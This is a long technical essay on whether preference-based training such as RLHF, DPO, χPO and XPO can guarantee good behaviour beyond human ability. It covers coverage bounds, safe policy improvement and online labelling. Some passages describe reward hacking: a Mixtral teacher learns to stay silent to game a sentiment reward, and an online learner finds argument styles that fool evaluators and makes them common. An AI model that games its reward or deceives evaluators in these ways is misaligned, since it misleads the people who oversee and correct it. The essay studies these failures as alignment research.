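Both policies' probabilities add up to 1, so at least one response $b$ has $z(b) \le 1$. For that response, $z(b) + \log z(b)$ is at most 1. The difference in reward is at most $R_{\max}$, and for any response that became likelier, $\log z(a)$ is positive and can be dropped. This leaves

$$z(a) \le 1 + \frac{R_{\max}}{\beta}$$

With $R_{\max} = 1$ and $\beta = 0.01$, the cap is 101. A response with a probability of one in a million under the reference policy can rise to at most about one in ten thousand, however good it is and however many labels confirm it. The same cap applies to the combined probability of all good answers, however many forms they take. If that total is one in a million under the reference policy, it can also rise to only about one in ten thousand. If it is 1%, the cap allows a policy that gives good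 answers almost every time.

In the three-response example, the penalty lowers reward even when the algorithm knows the true rewards. With $\beta$ set to 0.002, about what the theory recommends for competing with the best response at a million labels, the optimal policy under the penalty gives the best response only 20% of the time and earns 0.68. The greedy learner, working from noisy labels, earned 1.

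This ceiling is real, but it applies to a particular penalty at a particular strength. Developers choose $\beta$, and the theory lets them lower it as they collect more labels. With the inputs from the worked example and one $\beta$ for all comparators, the recommended value at a million labels is about 0.066, which gives a cap of 16. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.01 takes about 44 million labels. Quadrupling the labels halves $\beta$ and roughly doubles the cap, so the ceiling rises slowly, and the number of labels needed for very rare answers becomes impractically large.

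### Why the KL penalty protects less

With a KL penalty alone, the same derivation gives

$$z(a) \le e^{R_{\max}/\beta}$$

At $\beta = 0.01$ this is $e^{100}$, or more than $10^{43}$, which is effectively no cap, since even a one-in-a-million response can end up with virtually all of the policy's probability.

The KL penalty's freedom to favor rare responses does harm when the reward estimate is wrong. Suppose training overestimates a worthless one-in-a-million response, scoring it 0.2 above all the others. With the KL penalty at $\beta = 0.01$, the optimized policy gives that response 99.8% of the time. With the mixed penalty, the policy gives it about 18 times in a million. The inequality that limits this mistake also limits a rare excellent answer, because the algorithm can't tell the two apart when responses are poorly covered.

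Developers can make the KL penalty stronger, but they lose much of the benefit of more data. In Huang and colleagues' four-response construction with $n$ pairs, a KL-penalized policy overoptimizes unless $\beta$ is above $1/(2\log n)$. With a million pairs, this threshold is 0.036, whereas χPO can use a $\beta$ of around 0.001. Halving the KL threshold would require squaring the number of pairs.

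Under either penalty, the optimal policy can still make a response much less likely, by a factor of up to roughly $e^{R_{\max}/\beta}$. Pessimistic training can therefore almost eliminate bad answers that the reference policy gives often, even while it barely raises the rate of rare good ones.

Not every pessimistic method has such a cap. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* trains the reward model to fit the labels while giving low scores to the policy that exploits it. The policy can then maximize this reward with no penalty for distance. FREEHAND could also favour a response missing from the data if every reward function consistent with the labels rates it highly. For such methods, how far the policy can move depends on what the labels imply about unfamiliar responses.

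### Does the argument prove too much?

Leaving the certified region presumably does not mean that a model has failed. The previous section gave probability ratios, measured in ordinary models, that no realistic dataset could certify. If leaving the region meant failure, most preference-trained models would count as failures, even though they are known to work.

Experiments with the pessimistic reward model support this objection. On a standard dataset of summaries, reinforcement learning without a distance penalty produced a policy that was far from the data in KL divergence but performed about as well as, or better than, policies trained with DPO, χPO and another recent method. On film reviews, where the true reward is available for checking, the policy scored well above the baselines. The paper concludes that KL penalties can exclude good policies.

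None of this shows better-than-human performance. With best-of-*n* sampling on the summaries, the same authors' method raised the win rate against human-written summaries from 32.0% to 39.2%, so the human version still won most of the time. But the objection only needs to show that a policy can be far from the data and still be good. It does, so I think it succeeds against the step from 3 to 4.

We know that systems trained without a guarantee work because people could check their outputs. Anyone can compare a summary with the original post, for example. When DPO with a weak penalty collapsed in Huang and colleagues' experiment, a judge noticed, and a developer would have discarded that model. Training without a guarantee has a good record partly because developers discard such failures. If nobody can recognize a bad answer, a failed run may look like a success and be kept, so past success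 is much weaker evidence that the next system will work.

How much weight this reply deserves depends on what "beyond human" means. If people can recognize excellent answers that they couldn't have written, they can also spot most failures, and the record of ordinary training carries over fairly well. For a long proof or a large program, how well it carries over depends on how much help evaluators get. For advice on an institution that should last fifty years, the reply applies fully, and past success without proof gives little reassurance.

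Still, the reply supports conclusion 3 but not conclusion 4. It gives a reason to care that a guarantee is missing, not a reason to expect failure. It is also a reason to doubt the guarantee, since evaluators who can't see a failure can't label it correctly.

### A test for claims about limits

A claim describes a limit on ability if training a system that succeeds would contradict it. Otherwise, it describes a limit on proof. A limit on ability holds only under the conditions the claim holds fixed, which may be the algorithm, the penalty strength, the dataset, or the assumption that labels on one response reveal nothing about another.

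| Result | Would a success contradict it? | What could move the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Performance bound for χPO (Huang and colleagues) | No | More labels, or a sharper analysis |
| Exponential error bound for importance sampling (Jiang and Xie) | No | A method that uses the structure of the problem |
| Minimax lower bounds (Rashidinejad and colleagues; Kim and colleagues) | Only reliable success across the whole family would | More labels, a narrower family, or data from elsewhere |
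| Cap on probability ratios for χPO's optimal policy (Huang and colleagues) | Yes, if that policy exceeded the cap | A smaller $\beta$, or a different form of pessimism |
| No competing with actions that never appear in the data (Gabbianelli and colleagues) | Yes, if the learner succeeded reliably | New labels, or information shared between responses |

The minimax bounds fall between a limit on proof and a limit on ability. No offline method can do well on every problem in the family, so no proof that covers the whole family can guarantee better results than the bounds allow, but a method may still succeed on a particular problem. Kim and colleagues also show that a learner that collects new labels as it trains can match the accuracy of an offline method with far fewer labels, so the claim has to specify the data source.

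Conclusion 4 is a claim about ability, because a single beyond-human system aligned through preference data would refute it. Premise 1 would still hold if such a system existed, so anyone defending conclusion 4 has to argue from one of the ceilings in the last two rows and show that developers can neither relax the penalty nor obtain the missing information.

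## Certifying that training does not make a system worse

A developer who already has an acceptable model may not need proof that training will match an excellent comparator. *Safe policy improvement* asks for less. Training must leave the system no worse than a chosen *baseline*, usually the policy that produced the data. For a margin $\zeta$ and a failure probability $\delta$, the requirement is

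$$\Pr\big[\,J(\hat\pi) \ge J(\pi_b) - \zeta\,\big] \ge 1 - \delta$$

where $J(\pi_b)$ is the baseline's average true reward. This goal avoids premise 2. However far a beyond-human policy lies from the data, the data always covers the baseline that produced it. But a method can also meet the requirement by changing nothing, so its value depends on how much improvement it still allows.

### The reference policy as comparator

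The coverage bound already limits how much worse training can make a system. When the comparator is the reference policy, $C$ is 1, and in the worked example with a million labels the bound allows a loss of 0.066. Huang and colleagues describe the result as a policy that is "never much worse than" the reference.

A loss of 0.066 is small. If every answer became worse by that amount, evaluators would prefer the old answer in 51.6% of comparisons. Tightening the margin to 0.01 takes about 44 million labels, but higher confidence takes comparatively few extra labels. If the example's failure probability is 5%, cutting it to 0.1% only raises the allowed loss from 0.066 to 0.072. A developer can therefore demand high confidence, and should expect most of the labels to go toward tightening the margin.

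The guarantee also depends on the penalty strength $\beta$, because one term of the full bound is inversely proportional to $\beta$. That term is 0.066 at the recommended $\beta$ of 0.066, but it rises to 0.66 if $\beta$ is a tenth as large. Lowering $\beta$ without collecting more labels lets rare good answers become more common, as the previous section explained, but it removes most of the protection against the system getting worse.

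### Testing a candidate before accepting it

*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) bases the guarantee on a statistical test instead of the training method. The test uses records of the baseline's actions and the rewards it received.

1. The user chooses a floor for the average reward, such as the baseline's estimated performance, and a failure probability $\delta$.
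2. The algorithm searches one fifth of the records for a single promising policy, the candidate.
3. In the other four fifths, it multiplies each recorded reward by how many times likelier the recorded behaviour is under the candidate than under the baseline. The average of these weighted rewards estimates the candidate's performance without running it.
4. It computes a lower confidence limit for that estimate. If the limit reaches the floor, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found" and the developer keeps the baseline.

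The split keeps the search from biasing the test. If the algorithm tested two bad policies on the same records, each with a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passed could be as high as 10%, and real searches compare far more than two policies.

Thomas and colleagues calculate the confidence limit in three ways. The strictest assumes nothing about how the weighted rewards are distributed and needs the most data. On Mountain Car, a standard simulated driving task, it never changed the policy with 50 recorded episodes but found an improvement with 900. A bootstrap version, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the records, could certify improvements with as few as 50 episodes when the algorithm ran repeatedly. It may exceed the stated error rate, although in these runs all versions wrongly accepted a policy less than 0.6% of the time, below the allowed 5%.

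Preference data fits this scheme if the recorded reward is 1 when a response beat its partner and 0 when it lost. The floor is then a 50% win rate against the baseline, and the test doesn't rely on the Bradley-Terry model. It also doesn't matter how the developer found the candidate, so the training method doesn't have to be pessimistic.

Step 3 is the obstacle for language models. Its weights are the probability ratios that make Jiang and Xie's error bound for importance sampling exponential. If a candidate mostly gives answers that the baseline almost never gives, nearly every record gets a weight close to zero. The estimate is then usually far too low, and the test rejects the candidate however good it is. This error is on the safe side, but it most affects the candidates that differ most from the baseline.

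### Copying the baseline where the data is thin

*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) describes a training method, SPIBB, that changes a baseline policy only where there is enough data. SPIBB counts how often each action appears in each situation. If the count is below a threshold, the new policy copies the baseline's probability for that action. All the remaining probability goes to the action with the highest estimated value among those that reach the threshold.

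Suppose a baseline gives four types of response to a certain kind of prompt, the data contains 1,000 rewarded responses, and the threshold is 100.

| Response type | Times seen | Average reward | Baseline probability | SPIBB probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 0.4 | 50% | 0% |
| B | 300 | 0.6 | 30% | 96% |
| C | 160 | 0.2 | 16% | 0% |
| D | 40 | 0.9 | 4% | 4% |

If the averages are accurate, the new policy is worth 0.61, compared with 0.45 for the baseline, but always giving D would be worth 0.9. Type D stays at 4% whatever its quality, because its 40 appearances fall short of the threshold.

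The records already make it very likely that D is better than B, since the standard error of D's average is at most 0.08. The threshold looks more sensible when there are many rare types. With a thousand of them, each seen 40 times and with a true value of 0.5, the highest average could be about 0.75 by chance. A learner without a threshold would then switch from B to something worse.

More data raises the counts, but slowly for rare responses. Type D would reach the threshold after about 2,500 records. A type that the baseline produces once in a million responses would need about 100 million records.

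Laroche and colleagues also tried a variant that can lower the probability of an action with few samples but cannot raise it. This variant loses the formal guarantee, but in most of their experiments it was safer and performed better than the original. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) reports that a softer version of the rule improves both safety and average performance at a threshold of 10.

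Such low thresholds work in practice, but the theorem gives them little support. One test used a grid with 25 positions and four moves, where returns run from 0 to 1. At a threshold of 20 and a failure probability of 5%, the theorem allows a loss of about 128, minus the estimated improvement. The evidence for safety comes from the experiments, in which Laroche and colleagues generated 100,000 datasets and measured average performance over the worst 1% of runs. Ordinary offline learning improved on the baseline on average but fairly often produced a disastrous policy, because some actions appeared only once or twice in the data and looked good by chance. SPIBB mostly avoided such policies, but when the baseline was poor and the data scarce, it was too conservative and ordinary learning did better.

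SPIBB requires the baseline's probabilities. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) proves safety bounds for finite problems in which the learner estimates these probabilities from the data. A developer who samples from their own language model has the exact probabilities, but a long response almost never occurs twice. If every distinct text counts as its own action, no text reaches the count threshold and SPIBB returns the baseline unchanged. In a helicopter navigation task, Laroche and colleagues replaced exact counts with a measure of how many similar situations the data contained. Doing the same for text requires a trustworthy measure of when two answers are similar enough for data about one to count as evidence about the other.

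### Measuring the worst case against the baseline

Ordinary pessimism chooses the policy with the highest worst-case value, but with little data that policy can still be worse than the baseline. Suppose the baseline gives answers A and B equally often, and the few available labels fit two reward functions.

| Reward function | A | B | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.70 |
| Second | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.35 |

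The ordinary pessimist always gives B, which is worth 0.4 under both functions. If the first function is true, B is worth 0.30 less than the baseline.

*Relative pessimism* maximizes the worst-case difference from the baseline instead:

$$\hat\pi \in \arg\max_{\pi}\ \min_{r}\ \big[J_r(\pi) - J_r(\pi_b)\big]$$

Here $r$ ranges over the reward functions that fit the data, and $J_r$ is the average reward under $r$. In the example, always giving B has a worst case of −0.30, always giving A has −0.05, and keeping the baseline has 0. No policy has a worst case above 0, so the relative pessimist keeps the baseline.

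Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, turn this idea into an algorithm, ATAC, for problems with many successive decisions. ATAC trains a policy against a critic, which looks for a way of valuing actions that roughly fits the data and makes the policy look as bad as possible next to the baseline. A parameter $\beta$ sets how closely the critic has to fit the data. (A larger $\beta$ means less pessimism here, the reverse of its role in χPO.)

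With unlimited data, the final policy is no worse than the baseline for any $\beta$ of zero or more. The proof assumes that the true values are among the critic's options, so the critic's score can't exceed the policy's true advantage, up to a constant scaling factor. It also assumes that training could choose the baseline, whose score is always zero. The highest-scoring policy therefore scores at least zero, so its true advantage is also at least zero. With finite data, the guarantee allows the final policy to be worse than the baseline by a margin that accounts for sampling error.

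A guarantee that holds for every $\beta$ is useful because developers have no reliable way to tune $\beta$ from a fixed dataset. They can start at zero, where ATAC imitates the baseline without using the recorded rewards, and raise $\beta$ from there. On one control task, ATAC beat the baseline for values from 0.01 to 10, while ordinary pessimism did so only in a narrow range.

For preference labels, FREEHAND already works this way, and it gives the same protection if its fixed source of responses is the baseline.

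How much this caution reduces performance depends partly on how long the policy will be in use. *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning* (Sentenac, Lee and Szepesvari, 2025) studies a learner that starts with old data, then repeatedly chooses among a few options and sees the results. Over a short period, a pessimistic learner competes well with the policy that produced the data, while an optimistic one spends too much time on options it knows little about. Over a long period, the optimistic learner does better, because the pessimistic one may never discover that a neglected option is the best.

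### Losses over repeated rounds

Developers often train a model in several rounds, each starting from the result of the last. If each of ten rounds has a certificate that allows a loss of up to 0.066, the total loss can reach 0.66. If it did, and the loss fell evenly on all answers, evaluators would prefer the original model's answers 66% of the time, even though every round had passed.

The failure probabilities also add up, so ten rounds at 5% each allow up to a 50% chance that at least one certificate is wrong. The 2015 paper incorrectly gave this bound as $2\delta$ for any number of rounds $k$. Thomas (2017), in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015*, corrected it to $k\delta$ and noted that the true probability may be lower.

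To keep the total margin over ten rounds at 0.066 and the total failure probability at 5%, each round would need a margin of 0.0066 and a failure probability of 0.5%. The smaller margin alone requires about 100 million labels per round.

A better solution is to compare every new policy with the original baseline. Thomas and colleagues do this in the repeated version of their test, holding the floor fixed at the first policy's estimated performance. The allowed losses then no longer accumulate, although the failure probabilities still do. The drawback under the coverage bound is that a different policy is producing the data by the tenth round, so the original baseline's coefficient may be well above 1 unless the developers keep enough of the early labels.

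### What the certificate is worth beyond human ability

A certificate of this kind shows only that a trained policy is no worse than its baseline. If the baseline flatters users or repeats a common misconception, a policy that does the same still qualifies. To conclude that a system that outperforms its human evaluators is good, one would first have to show by other means that its baseline was good.

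The requirement also applies to average performance across prompts. A policy that gains 0.01 on 99% of prompts and loses 0.9 on the remaining 1% is slightly better than its baseline on average. That may be tolerable in a summarizer, but it defeats the purpose of the certificate in a system whose rare mistakes are disastrous. A developer could require a separate certificate for each class of prompt, but each class would then need enough labels of its own.

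The guarantee is about the reward that generates the evaluators' labels. If evaluators consistently favour a persuasive wrong answer, a move toward such answers counts as an improvement under the certificate.

The weaker goal is therefore only a partial answer to conclusion 3. Preference data can support a guarantee for a policy it covers poorly, but only a guarantee that the policy is no worse than its baseline. This is useful when people can already vouch for the baseline, but it doesn't show that the new, harder-to-judge abilities are any good.

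### Staying close to an imitator

Developers might seek a different kind of safety by keeping a system close to a model of trusted human behaviour. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this can fail even when the humans are entirely trustworthy, because the model only imitates them.

Suppose people would never take a certain action in some situation, but the imitator gives it a probability of one in a thousand because its training data contains few similar situations. A policy that always takes the action there has a KL divergence of only 6.9 nats from the imitator, but an infinite divergence from the people.

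Their main theorem concerns an idealized imitator that assigns weight to every computable hypothesis about the humans, with more weight on shorter ones. Each hypothesis has a variant that makes the same predictions until some unprecedented event and then predicts reward-maximizing behaviour. Data from before the event cannot distinguish the two. If describing the switch takes 20 extra bits, the variant's weight is at least about a millionth of the original's. An optimizer can then adopt the reward-maximizing behaviour with a total KL divergence from the imitator of about 14 nats, however long the behaviour continues. More training data barely helps, because simple unprecedented events keep occurring.

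Whether that behaviour is harmful depends on the reward. Cohen and colleagues assume that the reward is imperfect and that scoring almost perfectly on it is dangerous.

In their experiment, the language model Mixtral played a teacher talking to a student, and a sentiment classifier rewarded the teacher for positive replies from the student. The KL budget for the whole 256-token conversation was 10 or 20. The teacher learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward, and silence left room for many replies. Most of the KL divergence came at the start, when the teacher switched to silence. GPT-3.5-turbo chose the original model's teaching over the budget-10 version's in 84.7% of comparisons and over the budget-20 version's in 88.7%.

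The result shows that a modest KL budget can permit behaviour that hardly any real teacher would show. It doesn't test the whole theory, because the reward was crude and silence is a simple behaviour for reasons unrelated to maximizing reward. In the conference version of their paper, published in July 2025, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues still described current systems as too weak to show the predicted failure exactly.

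If the whole interaction counts as one response, χPO's cap on probability ratios would limit this kind of switch much better, but it would also limit equally rare excellent conduct just as much.

Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator. It keeps several plausible models of the humans, gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns, and asks for help with the remaining probability. If the set includes an accurate model of the humans, any policy within a given KL budget of the imitator is also within that budget of the humans. PEPO similarly takes the lowest probability. But nobody knows how to compute Cohen and colleagues' imitator at a realistic scale, and they acknowledge that the restriction could limit superhuman performance.

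A commenter on the LessWrong post about the paper presses that last point, arguing that the plan seems to work only until someone wants the AI to do what they could not do themselves, and that they then need a more direct account of good and bad. Another commenter argues that anyone who can extrapolate past rewards to a new situation can probably extrapolate normal behaviour too. Someone replies that reward may generalize further than behaviour, since a person can reward a won chess game or a cure for malaria without recognizing the steps as ones they might have taken. The chess example supports this reply, because people can recognize a win they could not have achieved. The reply applies less well to an institution meant to last fifty years, because people cannot recognize the right steps or see in time whether the result is right.

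## Collecting new labels on the model's own answers

Premise 1 is about learning from a fixed dataset. Developers can instead collect new labels during training, on answers from the partly trained model. The labeled answers then change as the model changes, so answers that were rare in the first batch can become common in later ones.

In the earlier example, the reference policy gives good answers 1% of the time, and a comparator that gives only good answers has a coefficient of 100. If a first round of training raises the rate of good answers to 20%, data from the new policy can cover that comparator with a coefficient of 5. With the inputs of the earlier worked example, the guarantee allows a shortfall of up to 0.66 with a million labels on the first policy's answers, and up to 0.15 with a million labels on the new policy's answers, provided the developers run χPO again with the new policy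 as its reference.

### Online DPO round by round

The simplest method of this kind is online DPO. In the version that Kim and colleagues analyse, each round has four steps.

1. Sample two responses to each prompt from the current policy.
2. Ask an evaluator which one is better.
3. Fit a new policy to these labels with the ordinary DPO loss, which still measures distance from the original reference policy.
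4. Use the new policy to generate the next round's responses.

Theorists call this sampling *passive*, because nothing in the procedure seeks out unusual responses.

Kim and colleagues track the distance $r$ between the current policy's parameters and those of the target, the best policy under the KL penalty. The current policy's coverage coefficient for the target is at most $e^{2r}$. After the next round, the squared distance is at most proportional to that coefficient divided by the number of new labels. A closer policy therefore produces better data, which brings the next policy even closer to the target. They call this the coverage improvement principle.

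The table below treats both bounds as exact and uses a batch just large enough for the first round to halve the distance.

| Stage | Distance from the target | Coefficient for covering the target |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4.6 | 10,000 |
| After round 1 | 2.3 | 100 |
| After round 2 | 0.23 | 1.6 |
| After round 3 | 0.029 | 1.06 |

If only the starting policy's responses were labeled, the coefficient would stay at 10,000, and reaching a distance of 0.029 would take about 6,300 batches instead of three.

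To reach a distance of $\varepsilon$, up to constants and logarithmic factors, the two approaches need

$$n_{\text{offline}} \gtrsim \frac{C}{\varepsilon^2}, \qquad n_{\text{online}} \approx \max\left(\frac{R^2}{\varepsilon^2},\ C\ln\frac{R}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

labels, where $R$ limits how far the target can be from the starting policy. The offline figure is a lower bound for the worst case. If $C$ is 10,000, $R$ must be at least 4.6. With $R$ at that value and $\varepsilon$ at 0.01, the offline learner needs about 100 million labels and the online learner about 210,000. (The paper's introduction gives only the second term of the online formula, about 60,000 here, but the first term is larger.)

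An $\varepsilon$ of 0.01 is a demanding goal because it requires getting the probability of every response right to within about 2%. At an $\varepsilon$ of 1, which allows errors of up to a factor of about 7, the offline formula gives 10,000 labels and the online formula gives 15,000. Collecting new labels greatly reduces the total needed when the goal is precision, but neither learner can reach even the looser goal with many fewer than $C$ labels.

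The theorem covers policies that differ from the starting policy only through a weighted sum of known features. Its $C$ is computed from those features and is never larger than the largest probability ratio, though it may be much smaller. The constants are large. With ten features and a $C$ of 10,000, halving the distance each round would take several hundred billion labels per round, even with the one unstated constant set to 1. Neither requirement is a realistic label budget, so the useful result is how the two requirements grow.

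If coverage improves quickly enough as the policy approaches the target, developers can use even fewer labels by varying the batch size. Kim and colleagues show that the first batch should be large because coverage is poor, and the last because high precision requires many labels, while the batches in between can be small.

### What the experiments show

Kim and colleagues first trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model to summarize posts, using a 6.9-billion-parameter reward model to supply the labels. Online DPO improved over five rounds. Offline DPO, which made five passes through the first round's labels, levelled off early and got worse after the first pass.

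They then trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open chat model, with another reward model as the evaluator. The test measured how often a judge preferred the model's answers to GPT-4 Turbo's, after a correction for length.

| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| None | 32.0% |
| Offline DPO, three passes | 41.3% |
| Online DPO, one round | 39.8% |
| Online DPO, two rounds | 43.2% |
| Online DPO, three rounds | 45.4% |

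Online DPO didn't do better on every test. After three rounds, it scored 55.5% on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, while offline DPO scored 57.2%.

In the summarization experiment, the online learner received new labels in every round and ended with five times as many as the offline learner. The experiment is good evidence that new labels help. But the offline learner might also have improved with five times as many labels, so it's unclear how much of the gain comes from labelling the current policy's answers.

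### Waiting for the first good answer

Passive sampling collects labels only on answers the model happens to produce. If the starting policy gives an excellent answer once in a million responses, a round of 10,000 pairs has about a 2% chance of containing it. If it doesn't appear, the next round is no more likely to contain it, unless training on labels for other answers happens to raise its probability.

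In *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) turn this into a lower bound, using an example with only two possible answers. The reference policy almost never gives the better one. With a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, every policy that online DPO produces in the first $\tfrac{1}{2}e^{1/(8\beta)}$ rounds falls short of the optimum by at least 1/8, with constant probability. At one labelled pair per round, that is about 134,000 rounds for a $\beta$ of 0.01 and about 36 billion for a $\beta$ of 0.005.

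Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, state the result in terms of coverage. In the worst case, passive sampling needs at least about

$$\min\left\{C,\ e^{R_{\max}/\beta}\right\}$$

labels. Here $C$ is the largest factor by which the optimal policy under the KL penalty makes any response likelier than the reference policy does. The second term is the cap on that factor derived earlier. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a $\beta$ of 0.1, the cap is about 22,000.

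This agrees with the coverage-improvement result, which requires each batch to contain at least about $C$ labels. The two-answer example is harder than many real problems because it has no intermediate answers. If a slightly better answer makes a much better one easier to reach, the policy can improve in steps. There may be no useful intermediate answers when a proof depends on one unusual idea.

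### Exploring on purpose

Xie and colleagues propose XPO, an algorithm designed to find unfamiliar answers. Unlike online DPO, it draws one response in each pair from the current policy and the other from the reference policy. It also adds a term to the training loss that favours policies that assign lower probability to the reference policy's earlier responses.

In the two-answer example, the reference policy almost always gives answer A, so online DPO gets pairs of A with A, which provide no information. XPO's extra term lowers the probability of A, so the probability of B must rise. Once B appears next to an A from the reference policy, an evaluator can compare them. Training on the labels then raises B's probability further if B is better and lowers it if B is worse. This is *optimism in the face of uncertainty*, a standard principle in reinforcement learning in which an algorithm acts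 as if an uncertain option were good, then either benefits from it or learns that it is bad.

Developers can combine optimism with the pessimism of χPO by using them at different stages. They can use an optimistic rule to choose which answers to send to evaluators and a pessimistic rule to choose which policy to release. This is safe only if evaluators can inspect the exploratory answers without anyone acting on them.

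XPO's guarantee replaces the reference policy's coverage with *coverability*, the coefficient for the source of responses that best covers all the candidate policies. With two answers, coverability is at most 2, because a source that gives each answer half the time covers every policy. The number of labels required then no longer grows exponentially as $\beta$ shrinks.

For text, the same argument gives a much weaker limit. A vocabulary of 50,000 allows about $10^{470}$ responses of 100 tokens, and coverability can be that large if the candidate policies share no structure. It can be far smaller if they do. For policies based on $d$ known features, Foster and colleagues put the number of labels at roughly $d^2/\varepsilon^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is now the allowed shortfall. With 100 features and a shortfall of 0.1, that is about a million labels, however rare the best answer is. XPO's own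 guarantee contains the same factor of $e^{2R_{\max}}$ as χPO's bound.

The experiments leave the practical benefit uncertain. Xie and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model for three rounds with the extra term (XPO) and without it (ordinary online DPO). On one chat benchmark, the final win rate was 29.4% with XPO and 27.3% with online DPO. On another, the rates were 27.2% and 24.9%. They caution that a different random seed can change these win rates by three to four points, which is more than either difference.

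### Labels are cheaper than search

XPO reduces the number of labels needed, but its training step may be very hard to compute. The extra term makes the loss non-convex, so a local search can settle on a policy far from the best one. Foster and colleagues therefore measure data and computing separately. The *data requirement* is the number of answers someone has to evaluate. The *computing requirement* is the number of answers the algorithm has to sample from a model, including those no evaluator sees.

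They prove that the amount of computation needed still depends on coverage, even when the algorithm explores deliberately. Their proof uses one prompt and one hidden good response. The algorithm has no list of responses or their features, so it learns about a response only by sampling it. It can search through possible policies until it finds one that favours the hidden response, but the number of attempts grows exponentially with the number of features. It can also sample from the reference policy until the response appears, which takes about $C$ samples. The only other alternative is to collect labels on a sizeable fraction of all possible responses.

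In the same paper, Foster and colleagues present SpannerSampling, an algorithm that needs few labels but many samples. It draws pairs from the reference policy, compares their features with those of pairs that already have labels, and requests a label only when a pair adds enough new information. The bound on the number of labels depends on the number of features and the desired accuracy, and it holds however many pairs the algorithm draws.

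| Method | Labels in the worst case | Sampled answers in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Online DPO | At least about $C$ | At least about $C$ |
| XPO | Can be independent of $C$ | At least about $C$, with no known efficient way to carry out the update |
| SpannerSampling | Independent of $C$ | About $C$, multiplied by factors for accuracy and number of features |

The distinction matters because the two costs can be very different. If a label costs a dollar and a sampled answer costs a hundredth of a cent, labeling a million answers costs $1 million, while sampling them costs $100. But if $C$ is a trillion, the samples alone cost $100 million. SpannerSampling also needs extra samples after training. Its final policy draws answers from the reference policy and rejects most of them, so each answer it gives can take about $C$ samples.

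One extension could greatly reduce the computation required. Foster and colleagues show that an algorithm can explore one token at a time if the optimal policy can be written as a next-token model with known features. The amount of computation then depends on coverage of individual tokens. In the background section's 500-word example, the ratio is only 1.05 for each word, compared with about 40 billion for the whole response.

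The lower bound holds for policies based on a weighted sum of features, and only for algorithms that obtain answers by sampling from models of that form. It does not apply to a developer who gets a good answer from an expert or a separate search program. Where the bound does apply, a modified version of premise 2 still holds. Developers no longer need a dataset that covers the excellent answers, but they do need a starting model that gives those answers often enough to find.

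### Every new label is taken to be correct

All of these guarantees assume that the evaluator's labels follow the true reward apart from random noise, an assumption Kim and colleagues state explicitly. If the evaluator's preferences differ from the true ones, the policy converges to the evaluator's.

The assumption is reasonable for answers that people can recognize as good but could not have written. Xie and colleagues hope that a model could gradually surpass its evaluators by repeatedly proposing such answers and learning from the labels.

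The same speed is dangerous when answers are hard to judge unaided. An offline learner may never discover a style of argument that reliably fools evaluators, because the starting model rarely produces it. An online learner can find that style, receive favourable labels on it and make it common within a few rounds, and it would find the style sooner if it explored deliberately.

New rounds also change what evaluators judge. Evaluators may label the first batch accurately because a weak model wrote it, but become less reliable as the answers get longer and more sophisticated. An accuracy test on the first batch would not reveal this, so developers would have to measure label accuracy again in each round, on answers from the current policy.

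The experiments above don't test the assumption in the case that matters most, when human evaluators judge a system that outperforms them. In each experiment, another model supplied the labels, and either that model or another automatic judge produced the final scores.

### When repeated training stalls or goes wrong

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) studied four rounds of training with a simulated evaluator. A 7-billion-parameter reward model stood in for the human evaluators and labelled responses to 1,000 instructions in each round. The developers' reward model had only 70 million parameters in the main experiments, and the policy had 410 million. For most settings, the experimenters repeated the whole process with eight random seeds.

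After the first round, policies more than about 200 nats of KL divergence from the starting model received negative scores from the simulated evaluator but high scores from the small reward model. After four rounds, policies that restarted from the original model in each round kept positive scores even at large distances. New labels therefore reduced overoptimization, but the gains became small after the third round, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth under every setting.

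How the developers reused earlier labels and models made a large difference. They got the best results by training each new reward model on all the labels so far and restarting the policy from the original model. Training only on the latest labels, or on a constant-size sample from all rounds, gave worse results. Averaging the reward models from different rounds was also worse than keeping all the data, although combining them worked better when they were larger.

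Continuing from the previous round's policy was riskier. These policies overoptimized again in the second round, and their average score from the simulated evaluator did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. A new reward model could identify the bad answers, but by then the policy's answers had become less varied, so further training had less variety to learn from. Starting from a blend of earlier policies worked better on average, but the worst runs still did not recover.

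Restarting has its own drawback for a system meant to go far beyond its starting point, because each round has to cover the whole distance from that point again. Wolf and colleagues acknowledge that this limits what continued optimization could gain.

The KL penalty can cause a different problem when it is measured from the previous round's policy, because the effect of the reward then accumulates. If training solves each round perfectly, five rounds with a penalty strength of 0.1 give the same policy as one round at 0.02. Kim and colleagues tested REBEL, an online method that fits the policy to reward differences and uses this kind of penalty. Its win rate rose to 43.8% after three rounds and fell to 42.9% after five. A version that corrects for the accumulation was still improving after five rounds, at 44.1%. REBEL's decline of less than one point is weak evidence by itself, but the theory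 predicts it.

A more basic failure can occur even if every label is correct. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) analyses how a policy affects the reward model that developers will train on its answers. Ordinary training treats the current reward model as fixed and moves the policy toward answers that the reward model overrates. Those answers then dominate the next batch of data. Retraining should correct those answers' scores, but if the reward model can't represent the true reward, correcting one error may create another. Gauthier and colleagues call the resulting failure to reach the best policy *alignment collapse*.

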